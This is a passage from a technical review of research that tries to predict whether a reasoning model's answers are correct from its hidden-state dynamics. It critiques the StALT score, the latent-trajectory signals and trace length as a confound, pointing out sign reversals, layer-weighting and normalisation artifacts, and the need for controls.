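When only a few tokens have the large value, centring can create the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose one hidden state in a hundred has 1,000 in its third coordinate and the rest have 0. The mean of that coordinate is 10. If we ignore the other two entries of the mean, subtracting it turns the ordinary vectors (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) into (1,0,−10) and (0,1,−10), and the cosine distance between them falls from 1 to about 0.01. Leaving the exceptional tokens out of the mean avoids this.

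*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows that such choices can reverse a result. The study compares trained models with a reference case in which every layer makes an equal update. In the main comparison, only Gemma-3-12B was above the reference, and this was because of its large values. It fell well below the reference when the researchers used only the first token after the start marker, when they scaled every token's hidden state to the same length, and when they removed the largest shared directions.

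### Large movements with little effect

Even a distance free of these distortions would not show how much a movement matters to the model. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the hidden states $A$ and $B$ at the last word after the first layer. Then they ran the first prompt again with a mixture in place of $A$,

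$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 50 values. At each one they measured how far the final hidden state had moved from that of the normal run.

For these prompts, equal movements had unequal effects. The output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the stretches with little change stable regions. Between two similar prompts, about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" coming from an old book, the smallest model's output changed at a nearly constant rate, which they interpret as movement within one region. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the movement.

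The same L2 distance can therefore leave the output almost unchanged or change it completely, depending on whether the movement crosses a boundary. The main experiments used models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and moved only the hidden state after the first layer, though preliminary tests of later layers gave similar results, except in Gemma. Janiak and colleagues measured the effect only at the position they changed, so a movement with no effect on the next word might still affect later tokens through the keys and values.

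The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the hidden states of sentences from those of their negated versions and averaged the differences. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector while Gemma-3-4B translated from English introduced a negation into 98% of the translations they tested. Random directions typically had no such effect. Temporal change counts movement in every direction equally, so it cannot distinguish a movement that reverses a sentence's meaning from an equally large one that has no effect.

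### Controls

Four controls would remove most of the other sources of change:

1. Matched tokens. Compare the same pair of successive tokens in an easy and a hard problem. The embeddings are then identical, and subtracting the easy difference from the hard one leaves only a difference in writes. In late layers the next token should match too, because the prediction shapes the hidden state there. A cheaper version subtracts each token's average hidden state at that layer, but the average needs many examples. In Quemy's data, which group positions by their next token, the noise in an average over five occurrences was 40% of the typical distance between tokens. Above 1,000 occurrences it was 2%.

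2. Centring. Find tokens with massive activations and set them aside, then subtract the mean of each layer before computing cosines. For L2 distances, where centring makes no difference, compare the results with and without the largest coordinates.

3. Results for each layer. Report temporal change layer by layer, divided by the spread of the hidden states at that layer. If an effect appears only near the output, successive predictions are the likeliest explanation. An effect in the middle layers is harder to explain by token identity.

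4. Shuffled text. Put the tokens of a trace in random order and run the model on them. The words are the same but the argument is gone, so any temporal change that remains does not require reasoning. It is also worth shuffling the hidden states recorded from the original trace. For two vectors drawn independently from the same trace, the average squared distance is exactly twice the variance of the hidden states, added up over all coordinates. If shuffled pairs separate correct from incorrect traces as well as successive pairs do, the measurement reflects how varied the trace is and not how the model moves from one token to the next.

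## The evidence that larger change accompanies reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura provide the most detailed evidence linking temporal change to reasoning. They first compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model without special reasoning training. Both models worked on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Because traces differ in length, the researchers rescaled each one to a common length. Then, at every layer and stage of the trace, they subtracted the average change in incorrect traces from the average change in correct ones.

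In Qwen3-0.6B, correct traces showed larger temporal change than incorrect ones, especially near the end. In Llama, the difference was small throughout. The difference in Qwen3-0.6B was largest in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and much smaller in history and law. Furuya and Tanimura took this as a sign that large change accompanies multi-step reasoning more than recall, and built a score to test the idea on other models.

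### How StALT works

StALT is short for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. The weight it gives to layer $l$ at token $t$ is a softmax of layer-wise change over all $L$ layers:

$$W[t,l]=\frac{\exp\left(\Delta_{\text{layer}}(t,l)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\exp\left(\Delta_{\text{layer}}(t,k)/\tau\right)}$$

Each token then gets the weighted sum of its temporal changes,

$$s_t=\sum_{l=1}^{L}W[t,l]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}(t,l)$$

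and StALT is the average of these sums over a trace of $T$ generated tokens, starting from the second:

$$\text{StALT}=\frac{s_2+s_3+\cdots+s_T}{T-1}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the layer with the largest layer-wise change. Furuya and Tanimura set it to 1.

Suppose a three-layer model has layer-wise changes of 5, 8 and 20 at some token, and temporal changes of 10, 12 and 40. The score weights each layer's temporal change according to its layer-wise change. With $\tau=1$, the third layer gets more than 99.999% of the weight, because its layer-wise change is 12 larger than the next largest and $e^{12}$ is about 163,000. The token therefore contributes about 40 to the score, whereas the plain average of the temporal changes is about 20.7.

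StALT requires only the hidden states, with no training or examples of correct answers. It measures the average change per token, so a trace that is twice as long can have the same score.

### Correct and incorrect answers

Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models (three sizes of Qwen3, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b) and two non-reasoning models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B). The models answered the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the harder competition problems of MATH-500, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the questions of MMLU-Pro, which the researchers split into STEM and other subjects.

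The paper compares StALT with several other scores that need no labels. The simplest is the number of generated tokens, negated because shorter traces are more often correct. Maximum probability, entropy and perplexity measure the model's confidence in its next-token predictions. CoE-R and CoE-C average the hidden states over a whole trace and measure how that average moves from layer to layer. The last two scores are plain averages, one of temporal change and one of layer-wise change.

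Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of StALT, then of unweighted temporal change, then of token count.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.63 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.50 / 0.58 |
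| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.42 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 / 0.37 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.33 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 / 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.39 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.54 |

Higher StALT is associated with correct answers in reasoning models. Its AUROC was above 0.5 in all 25 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, counting the two halves of MMLU-Pro separately. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the correct trace had the higher StALT in 74% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. The equivalent figure was 67% for unweighted temporal change and 70% for token count.

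Counting tokens does about as well, however. Over the 15 combinations with Qwen3 models, StALT beat token count nine times, tied four times and lost twice, with an average lead of only 0.015. With SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, it lost all ten comparisons, averaging 0.61 against token count's 0.70. Furuya and Tanimura call StALT competitive with strong baselines, which is fair for Qwen3, the family in which they first saw the pattern. StALT's lead of 0.04 on GPQA-Diamond for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B is also uncertain. With 198 questions, about half of them answered correctly, the standard error of a single AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.04. The researchers averaged over five runs, which removes some of the noise from random sampling of the text but not the uncertainty from using only 198 questions.

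Token count also predicts correctness, so StALT may merely detect short traces. Furuya and Tanimura checked this by sorting traces into groups of similar length and calculating the AUROC within each group. StALT still predicted correctness, so length does not fully explain the result. But they ran this check only on Qwen3-4B with MATH-500, and traces within a group still differed somewhat in length.

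### The sign changes between models

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, unweighted temporal change had an AUROC of 0.33, so the incorrect trace had the larger change in 67% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. Incorrect traces also tended to have the larger change on MATH-500, and with Llama on both datasets.

Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signature of reasoning is weak or missing in these two models. That would explain a score near 0.5, but 0.33 is as far from chance as 0.67. In Qwen2.5-Math, larger temporal change tends to accompany incorrect answers. The same reversal appears in a model with reasoning training, gpt-oss-20b, which scored 0.42 on GPQA-Diamond.

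The main evidence that large change indicates reasoning is that it accompanies correct answers in Qwen3. In Qwen2.5-Math it accompanies wrong answers, which may be because that model reasons hardest on the problems it gets wrong. Large change could then indicate reasoning in every model, but this explanation would undercut the evidence from Qwen3. If more reasoning can accompany failure in one model and success in another, we can't use correctness to identify which traces contain more reasoning.

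Changing which layers count can also change the sign. On the same Qwen2.5-Math traces, StALT scored 0.59 and the unweighted average scored 0.33. The sign can differ between models too. On GSM8K, CoE-R, which follows movement between layers, scored 0.75 with Qwen2.5-Math and 0.30 with Qwen3-8B. Anyone using such a score on a new model would first need traces with known answers to find out whether high values are good or bad.

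The difference between subjects is also weaker evidence than it first appears. StALT's AUROC fell from 0.77 on the STEM subjects of MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on the others for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.79 to 0.68 for Qwen3-4B. The AUROC of token count also fell, from 0.73 to 0.68 and from 0.74 to 0.68 respectively, so part of StALT's drop may be unrelated to hidden states. In law or history, a model can write a sensible argument that gets a fact wrong, which makes errors harder to detect from any feature of the trace.

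### Problem difficulty

An AUROC compares correct traces with incorrect ones. The description of the evaluation implies that each of the five runs contains one trace per problem, so every comparison within a run would be between different problems, and the correct trace would usually come from the easier one. Easier problems may lead to different wording, with more equations and fewer changes of plan, and temporal change varies with wording.

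Furuya and Tanimura's analysis of partial traces fits this explanation. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, StALT scored 0.69 using only the first quarter of each trace and 0.74 using the full trace, so most of the signal is present long before the model finishes the problem. Furuya and Tanimura suggest StALT could help monitor a model while it writes. That use doesn't depend on what causes the early difference, but the difference could reflect how hard the problem is as easily as how well the reasoning is going.

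Furuya and Tanimura also separated the reasoning trace from the answer that follows it. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, StALT scored 0.75 on the reasoning trace alone and 0.57 on the answer alone, which supports the view that the signal comes from the reasoning. But on GSM8K, it scored 0.81 on the reasoning trace and 0.82 on the answer, and the other two Qwen3 models also showed almost no difference. These GSM8K results contradict their statement that the answer section gives consistently lower discrimination. The final answer often repeats the main steps of the solution, so some real computation may take place there. Even so, if StALT measures deliberation, its score should drop more than this when the reasoning trace is excluded.

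A better test would compare several attempts at the same problem, which would hold difficulty constant. If Qwen3-8B solves a problem in three of five attempts, the successful attempts should have higher StALT than the failures. The five runs already contain the traces needed for this comparison.

### Thinking mode on and off

Correlations across problems and models cannot establish what raises the score, so Furuya and Tanimura also tried to change how much the model reasoned. They ran Qwen3-4B on 472 problems with whole-number answers from s1K-1.1, a collection of mostly mathematical questions with long worked solutions. If StALT tracks reasoning, it should rise when the model reasons more and fall when the model needs to reason less.

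One experiment compared the base model, which has not had the later training that produces a reasoning model, the finished Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and the same model with thinking on. StALT and accuracy both rose at each step, as the hypothesis predicts. Output length increased only modestly at the first step but a lot at the second, so length does not easily explain the first rise in StALT.

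Each step changes something besides the amount of reasoning. The base model and the finished model have different weights. Training can increase the norms of all the hidden states, which would increase L2 distances even if their directions stayed the same. StALT doesn't correct for this, although dividing it by the spread of each model's hidden states would.

Turning on thinking mode changes the text a model generates but not its weights. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) kept thinking mode off in its experiments with Qwen3-14B because thinking traces have their own style of wording, which would confound a comparison of hidden states. For example, a trace full of "wait" and "let me check" puts different words next to each other than a plain solution does. Comparing the same pairs of successive tokens in both modes would remove much of this difference.

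The result on GPQA-Diamond was the opposite. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B had the highest StALT of the three conditions and wrote the shortest answers. Turning thinking on nearly tripled answer length and raised accuracy substantially, but StALT fell to the base model's level.

Furuya and Tanimura suggest that dilution is responsible. GPQA-Diamond requires knowledge as well as reasoning, so its thinking traces mix calculation with recalling facts and comparing the options. Tokens used for recall would lower the average change. With thinking off, the model would have to fit its reasoning into fewer tokens, each with a larger change.

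This could be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. A short answer to the same question needs the relevant facts too, so dilution explains the result only if thinking mode adds more recall than reasoning. Packing is also hard to reconcile with the whole-number problems, where answers without thinking were again much shorter but had lower StALT. If packing raises the score in one case but not the other, something else must account for the difference.

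One could test this explanation by labeling each sentence of the GPQA traces as calculation, recall or comparison, without looking at the hidden states, and then computing StALT for each type. If the explanation is right, calculation should score about as high with thinking on as with thinking off, and recall should score lower. Without such a check, the hypothesis is too flexible, because one can interpret a rise in StALT with thinking mode as more reasoning and a fall as reasoning mixed with something else.

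Even if dilution is the right explanation, StALT would not measure how much a model reasons in total. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has an average change of 10 and one of 3,000 tokens has an average of 8, the longer answer has the lower score but 2.4 times as much total change. Thinking mode had the lower average score despite producing more correct answers, but within that mode, correct GPQA traces still tended to score higher than incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 for this model.

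### Giving the model the solution

In the next experiment, Furuya and Tanimura varied how much of the solution they included in the prompt. The model received no help, the first half of a solution written by DeepSeek-R1 (another reasoning model), the full solution, or the full solution with the final answer. They expected StALT to fall as the help increased, because the model would have less left to work out.

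As the help increased, accuracy rose and the outputs became much shorter. Average StALT fell with half a solution but returned almost to its starting level with a full one, even though StALT fell among both correct and incorrect traces as help increased. The researchers attribute the average's recovery to the larger share of correct traces, which have higher scores. They conclude that the supplied solution replaced internal computation.

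Splitting the traces by correctness is a problem because the help also changes which problems the model gets right. Suppose three problems have StALT scores of 12, 9 and 6, and the model solves only the first. The average is 12 for correct traces and 7.5 for incorrect ones. If a hint then lets the model solve the second problem as well, without changing any of the scores, the averages drop to 10.5 for correct traces and 6 for incorrect ones, while the overall average stays at 9.

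Both group averages have fallen, although no trace changed its score. The result with full solutions looks similar. Both group averages fell, more answers were correct, and the overall average stayed close to where it started. Re-sorting traces between groups cannot change the overall average, so it cannot explain the half-solution condition, where that average also fell. The help therefore probably did lower some scores. Comparing each problem's scores across the four prompts would show by how much.

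Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B produced the same decline in both groups, but the problem with re-sorting applies there too. Even a real decline could come from differences in the text, because a model given a full solution can copy or summarise it, and so writes something quite different from a model that has to work out the solution itself.

### Training on the solutions

Finally, Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the 472 problems and tested it on the same problems. During training, accuracy improved slightly while StALT fell steadily. The traces also became shorter, but more gradually. The researchers suggest that the model came to rely on memorised patterns and did less computation of its own.

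The training settings make extensive memorisation doubtful. Ten passes through 472 examples in batches of 64 amount to fewer than 100 updates, each with a small learning rate. The model also improved only slightly on the problems it trained on, and it should have improved more if it had memorised their solutions.

StALT also fell on GPQA-Diamond, where memorised answers cannot be the reason because the fine-tuned model had seen none of the solutions. Accuracy fell on this test too, and Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the training had weakened the model's broader reasoning. They therefore explain the decline in StALT one way when accuracy rises and another way when it falls. A simpler possibility for both cases is that training on another model's traces changes how Qwen3-4B writes, or the length of its hidden-state vectors, whatever the test. Fine-tuning a second copy on DeepSeek-R1's solutions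 to different problems would help to test this. If StALT on the 472 problems fell just as much, the cause would be the training in general and not the availability of the answers.

### Size and direction

Furuya and Tanimura also varied the score. The cosine scores behind their claim about size and direction measure similarity, so subtracting each AUROC from 1 gives the AUROC for cosine distance. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this changes 0.17 to 0.83, almost equal to StALT's 0.84.

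On harder datasets, StALT still scores higher than the cosine version. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, StALT scores 0.74 and the converted cosine score is 0.64. But only StALT weights the layers, so it is fairer to compare the cosine version with unweighted L2 change, which scored 0.67. Most of StALT's advantage here comes from the weighting. A fair comparison with StALT itself would need a cosine version with the same weights, which nobody has reported.

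Converting the cosine score to a distance also removes an apparent contrast between models with and without reasoning training. Furuya and Tanimura note that cosine scores do well in the two models without it, and suggest that direction may still be informative when the reasoning signature is absent. For Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, the cosine score was 0.67 and the L2 score 0.33. Converted to a distance, the cosine score is also 0.33, so the two measures agree about which traces move more, as they do in Qwen3.

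The sign also matters for two other results. "Reversed StALT" weights layer-wise change by temporal change, instead of the other way around. Furuya and Tanimura describe its performance on the mathematics problems as often close to random. But on GSM8K its AUROC for Qwen3-4B was 0.21, which is about as informative as 0.79, because correct traces reliably had lower values. The perplexity baseline may have the wrong sign. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K was 0.26, while entropy and maximum probability, two closely related measures of confidence, both scored 0.74.

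### Which layer StALT measures

StALT gets much of its advantage from the weighting, so it matters which layers receive the weight. Furuya and Tanimura varied the temperature $\tau$ to see how sensitive the score is. The table below shows AUROCs on MATH-500. The first column is the limit in which only the layer with the largest layer-wise change counts, and the last is the limit in which all layers count equally.

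| Model | Top layer only | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=5$ | $\tau=10$ | $\tau=100$ | All layers equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.672 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.444 | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.554 |

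Furuya and Tanimura take the stable results as a sign that the exact temperature is unimportant. In the Qwen3 models, the results are probably stable because the score, a weighted average over layers (36 in Qwen3-8B), in effect uses only one layer at each token. If several layers shared the weight at $\tau=1$, raising the temperature to 10 would spread it further and should change the ranking of at least some traces. The AUROC barely changes even at $\tau=100$, so the top layer must usually lead the next one by a wide margin, probably hundreds of units.

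The choice of temperature $\tau$ can greatly affect the result. In SmolLM3, the top layer alone gives an AUROC of 0.717, but at $\tau=10$, where other layers also contribute, the AUROC falls below chance. The default of $\tau=1$ works for this model because it still singles out the top layer. The same temperature may fail in a model whose layers make larger or smaller changes.

The paper doesn't name the selected layer or say whether it is the same at every token. It could be the last layer, partly because of how the software stores hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that for Qwen2 and Llama models, the Transformers library stores the last hidden state after the final normalisation but all the earlier ones before any normalisation. Furuya and Tanimura extracted their hidden states with the same library. If its Qwen3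 code works the same way and they used the stored values directly, the last layer-wise change would include the rescaling from the final normalisation.

The final normalisation could easily make the last layer's measured change the largest. If the stream has length 3,000 before the last layer and the normalisation reduces it to 200, the two stored vectors are at least 2,800 apart, even if the last layer added nothing. The softmax would then select the last layer at nearly every token, and StALT would be the distance between the final, normalised vectors of successive tokens.

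The output layer computes its next-token scores from these vectors. StALT would then mostly measure how much each prediction differs from the one before, and would measure little of the work in the middle of the network. It would also depend largely on the vectors' direction, because RMSNorm makes them nearly equal in length, apart from a learned rescaling of each coordinate. When length is fixed, the L2 distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them.

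It is unknown whether this happened, but it would be easy to check by counting how often each layer gets the most weight or by recomputing StALT without the last layer. If the AUROC for Qwen3-8B stayed near 0.74 with only middle layers included, the case for a link with internal computation would be considerably stronger.

### Cause and replication

Furuya and Tanimura acknowledge that their interventions do not isolate a single causal mechanism. The three interventions alter the prompt, the mode or the weights, so each changes the text and the hidden states together. Testing whether the movement itself contributes to correct answers would require changing the hidden states during generation, for instance by shrinking the difference between successive tokens at the selected layer, and checking whether accuracy falls. An equally large change in a random direction would serve as a control,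 since almost any disturbance can make a model perform worse.

The difference between correct and incorrect traces might also be detectable from the text alone. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) describes traces both with signals from inside the model and with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of each sentence. Correct and incorrect traces remained separate when described with sentence embeddings, which use no hidden states from the model being studied. The paper's measures differ from StALT, so this result doesn't show that StALT adds no information beyond the text. But it makes the text an obvious baseline, and none of Furuya and Tanimura's baselines measures the content of the traces.

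In a master's thesis that predates StALT, Hajrullahu (2025) recorded changes in hidden states while training models with rewards for correct answers. Attempts with stronger signals from these changes were substantially more likely to be correct. Vilas and colleagues had also predicted correct answers from slower changes in the hidden states of reasoning models. These results make a connection between hidden-state movement and correctness more credible, at least in some models.

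The closest independent study of token-to-token movement gives more reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found that a relation between how direct the path is and how difficult the problem is reversed once they corrected for trace length. This is not a test of StALT, because they did not measure how far the path moves per token and sampled only every tenth token. No independent replication of StALT appears to have been published by early October 2026.

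## Trace length as a rival explanation

In the Qwen3 models that Furuya and Tanimura tested, representations moved more per token in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Vilas and colleagues added up the movement over whole traces in three reasoning models and found a larger total in incorrect traces. Incorrect traces also tend to be longer, and a longer trace has more movement to add up. We therefore need to know how much of these results could come from length alone.

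### Three signals from averaged hidden states

Vilas and colleagues cut each reasoning trace into $N$ segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each segment, separately at every layer. Write $\bar h_n^{l}$ for the average of segment $n$ at layer $l$. Two kinds of difference follow:

$$u^{l}=\bar h_N^{l}-\bar h_1^{l}\qquad\qquad v_n^{l}=\bar h_n^{l}-\bar h_{n-1}^{l}$$

The drift $u$ runs from the first segment to the last, and each update $v_n$ from one segment to the next. From these they compute three scores, which they call Latent-Trajectory signals, and average each over the $L$ layers:

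$$\text{Net}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert u^{l}\rVert_2}{N}\qquad \text{Cumulative}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v_n^{l}\rVert_2$$

$$\text{Aligned}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n^{l}\cdot u^{l}}{\lVert v_n^{l}\rVert_2\,\lVert u^{l}\rVert_2}$$

Net Change is the length of the drift per segment. Cumulative Change is the total length of the path. Aligned Change is the average cosine between the updates and the drift, so it equals 1 if every update points in the drift's direction and is close to 0 if most point elsewhere.

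The three models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B. Each made five attempts at the GPQA-Diamond questions, the 30 AIME 2025 problems (from an American mathematics competition) and 180 travelling-salesman problems, which ask for a short route through 6 to 13 points.

| Signal | Mean AUROC | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Net Change | 0.71 | 0.28 |
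| Cumulative Change | 0.74 (sign reversed) | −0.38 |
| Aligned Change | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Vilas and colleagues conclude that a model's representations move further from their starting point, and more directly towards their end point, when reasoning succeeds than when it fails. Their signals did better on average than measures of movement between layers (0.58 and 0.67) and of confidence in the final answer (0.44 to 0.59).

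The confidence measures are slightly better than their reported scores suggest. Vilas and colleagues reversed the sign of Cumulative Change but apparently not that of entropy, even though entropy is low when a model is confident. With its sign reversed, entropy scores 0.77 for Phi-4 on GPQA, above all three Latent-Trajectory signals, but its average would still be only 0.56.

Some of the detailed correlations also look wrong. Phi-4's correlations on the route problems match the DeepSeek model's on AIME in seven of eight rows, and the eighth differs by 0.001, so someone probably pasted the wrong column. Net Change has an AUROC of 0.625 there, which allows a correlation of at most about 0.22, but the table lists 0.433. The AUROCs don't repeat this way, so they are safer to use.

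### What length alone would produce

Vilas and colleagues do not give the following calculation, but it needs only their definitions. The updates add up to the drift, because each one starts where the previous one ended. Suppose that at some layer every update has the same length $s$. Aligned Change at that layer is then

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n\cdot u}{s\,\lVert u\rVert_2}=\frac{u\cdot u}{(N-1)\,s\,\lVert u\rVert_2}=\frac{\lVert u\rVert_2}{(N-1)\,s}$$

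which is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path. Net Change is $\lVert u\rVert_2/N$ and Cumulative Change is $(N-1)s$. With $s$ fixed, all three scores depend only on the number of segments and on how fast the drift grows with it.

In a random walk, each update points in a new random direction. The drift after $N-1$ updates then has a typical length of $s\sqrt{N-1}$, which is $2s$ for 5 segments and $4s$ for 17. If the segment averages instead scatter around a fixed point, any two of them are about equally far apart, so the drift is about as long as a single update however long the trace gets. The table also includes a straight-line path.

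| Path | Segments | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 5 | 0.40$s$ | 4$s$ | 0.50 |
| Random walk | 17 | 0.24$s$ | 16$s$ | 0.25 |
| Scatter around a fixed point | 5 | 0.20$s$ | 4$s$ | 0.25 |
| Scatter around a fixed point | 17 | 0.06$s$ | 16$s$ | 0.06 |
| Straight line | 5 | 0.80$s$ | 4$s$ | 1 |
| Straight line | 17 | 0.94$s$ | 16$s$ | 1 |

For both the random walk and the scatter, the shorter trace has higher Net Change, lower Cumulative Change and higher Aligned Change. Vilas and colleagues found the same pattern in correct traces, but neither example involves reasoning. If incorrect traces are longer, the difference in length would produce all three results.

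Net and Aligned Change fall with length only if the drift grows more slowly than the number of segments, so the length explanation fails for a straight line. Vilas and colleagues divide the drift by $N$ to control for trace length, but this works only if the drift grows in proportion to length. If the drift hardly grows, dividing by $N$ makes Net Change little more than the inverse of the token count.

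### How much length says about correctness

Incorrect traces tend to be longer than correct ones. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, pooled data from three models and found that the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The two length distributions overlapped a good deal.

Incorrect answers are longer partly because models write more about hard problems and fail at them more often. But incorrect answers also tend to be longer than correct answers to the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) generated ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems with two small DeepSeek models. On problems with both correct and incorrect answers, the incorrect answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other, or about 11 to 12 extra segments of 500 tokens.

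Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested token count as a measure of confidence on ten datasets. On average, its AUROC was within two or three points of the AUROC of the models' stated confidence. Token count still predicted correctness after they adjusted for problem difficulty. They link it to words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model's next-token prediction is most uncertain. If the Latent-Trajectory signals mostly reflect length, they may still indicate how the solution is going, but counting tokens could give the same information.

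Devic and colleagues found that length became informative only after reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, averaging 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the rest. On a benchmark the researchers had not fitted it to, its AUROC was lower in every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. The link between length and correctness therefore need not depend on anything specific to reasoning models, and its strength varies with the task.

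Vilas and colleagues do not report the AUROC of token count on their own traces. In the nearest comparison, Furuya and Tanimura found that token count had an AUROC of 0.68 on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-8B. The three Latent-Trajectory signals had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 on the same questions with Qwen3-14B. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it gives no reason to think the hidden-state signals did better than token count.

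The appendices to the October 2025 version contain no comparison of traces of equal length and no regression on length. Vilas and colleagues published a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026, and its abstract doesn't mention a length control either. In the October appendices, they repeat the analysis with 300-token segments and get equivalent AUROCs. But the length explanation predicts this too, because a long trace has more segments than a short one whatever the segment size.

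### Unfinished traces and shortest answers

Trace length is a weaker explanation for the results Vilas and colleagues got from unfinished traces. They recomputed Net and Cumulative Change after every 500 tokens, using only the text up to that point. After 4,000 tokens, every trace still running has eight segments, so a difference in $N$ can't separate them. AUROCs above 0.6 were possible within those first 4,000 tokens.

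This fully controls for length only if the researchers left out traces that had already ended, and they don't say whether they did. Answers averaged 5,000 tokens in the benchmark where they were shortest, so quite a few traces probably ended before the 4,000-token mark. Including those traces would bring length back into the comparison. The AUROCs also generally rose as more of the trace was used, which could reflect either more evidence about the reasoning or growing differences in length.

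*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) compares hidden states by reasoning step rather than by token. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths in early steps and diverged late, and this divergence allowed correctness to be predicted during the reasoning with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Late divergence fits poorly with an early signal, though the two studies divide their traces differently. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that comparisons by step do not account for the effect of length.

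Vilas and colleagues also used the early signals to choose between attempts. A model started five attempts at a problem, and after 2,000 tokens a small classifier picked one to finish. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the chosen attempt was more accurate than a majority vote over five finished ones. The five attempts are at the same problem and are equally long when the classifier chooses, so neither difficulty nor length can explain a good choice. I would give this result more weight if the paper explained how the researchers separated the classifier's training problems from its test problems. The large percentage gains on AIME also amount to only one or two problems out of 30.

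Their other argument against length is that picking the shortest of five answers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average compared with a majority vote. They conclude that length alone is an unreliable guide. But a majority vote uses all five answers and is usually more accurate than a single answer. Comparing the shortest answer with one picked at random would show whether length helps.

The comparison was also uneven. When Vilas and colleagues tested their signals on finished traces, they accepted the first answer whose signal passed a threshold set on problems with known answers, and took a majority vote if none did. The shortest-answer rule had neither a threshold nor a fallback. A fairer rule would accept the first trace below a token limit set on the same problems.

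Trace length could still explain the main AUROCs even if choosing the shortest answer did worse in a fair comparison. The shortest-answer rule compares attempts at one problem, whereas the AUROCs pool traces from all the problems in a benchmark. If a model wrote 4,000 tokens on every easy problem and solved it, and 20,000 on every hard problem and failed, length would have a perfect AUROC but would be useless for choosing between attempts at the same problem.

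### Correcting for length

Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether harder problems change the shape of a reasoning model's path or just make it go on for longer. They used 500 competitive-programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles, in which the task is to determine whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

To measure difficulty, they ran 32 models on the problems and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It assumes that model $j$ solves problem $i$ with probability

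$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the problem's difficulty. The resulting difficulties had correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with outside measures such as the ratings of a programming-contest site.

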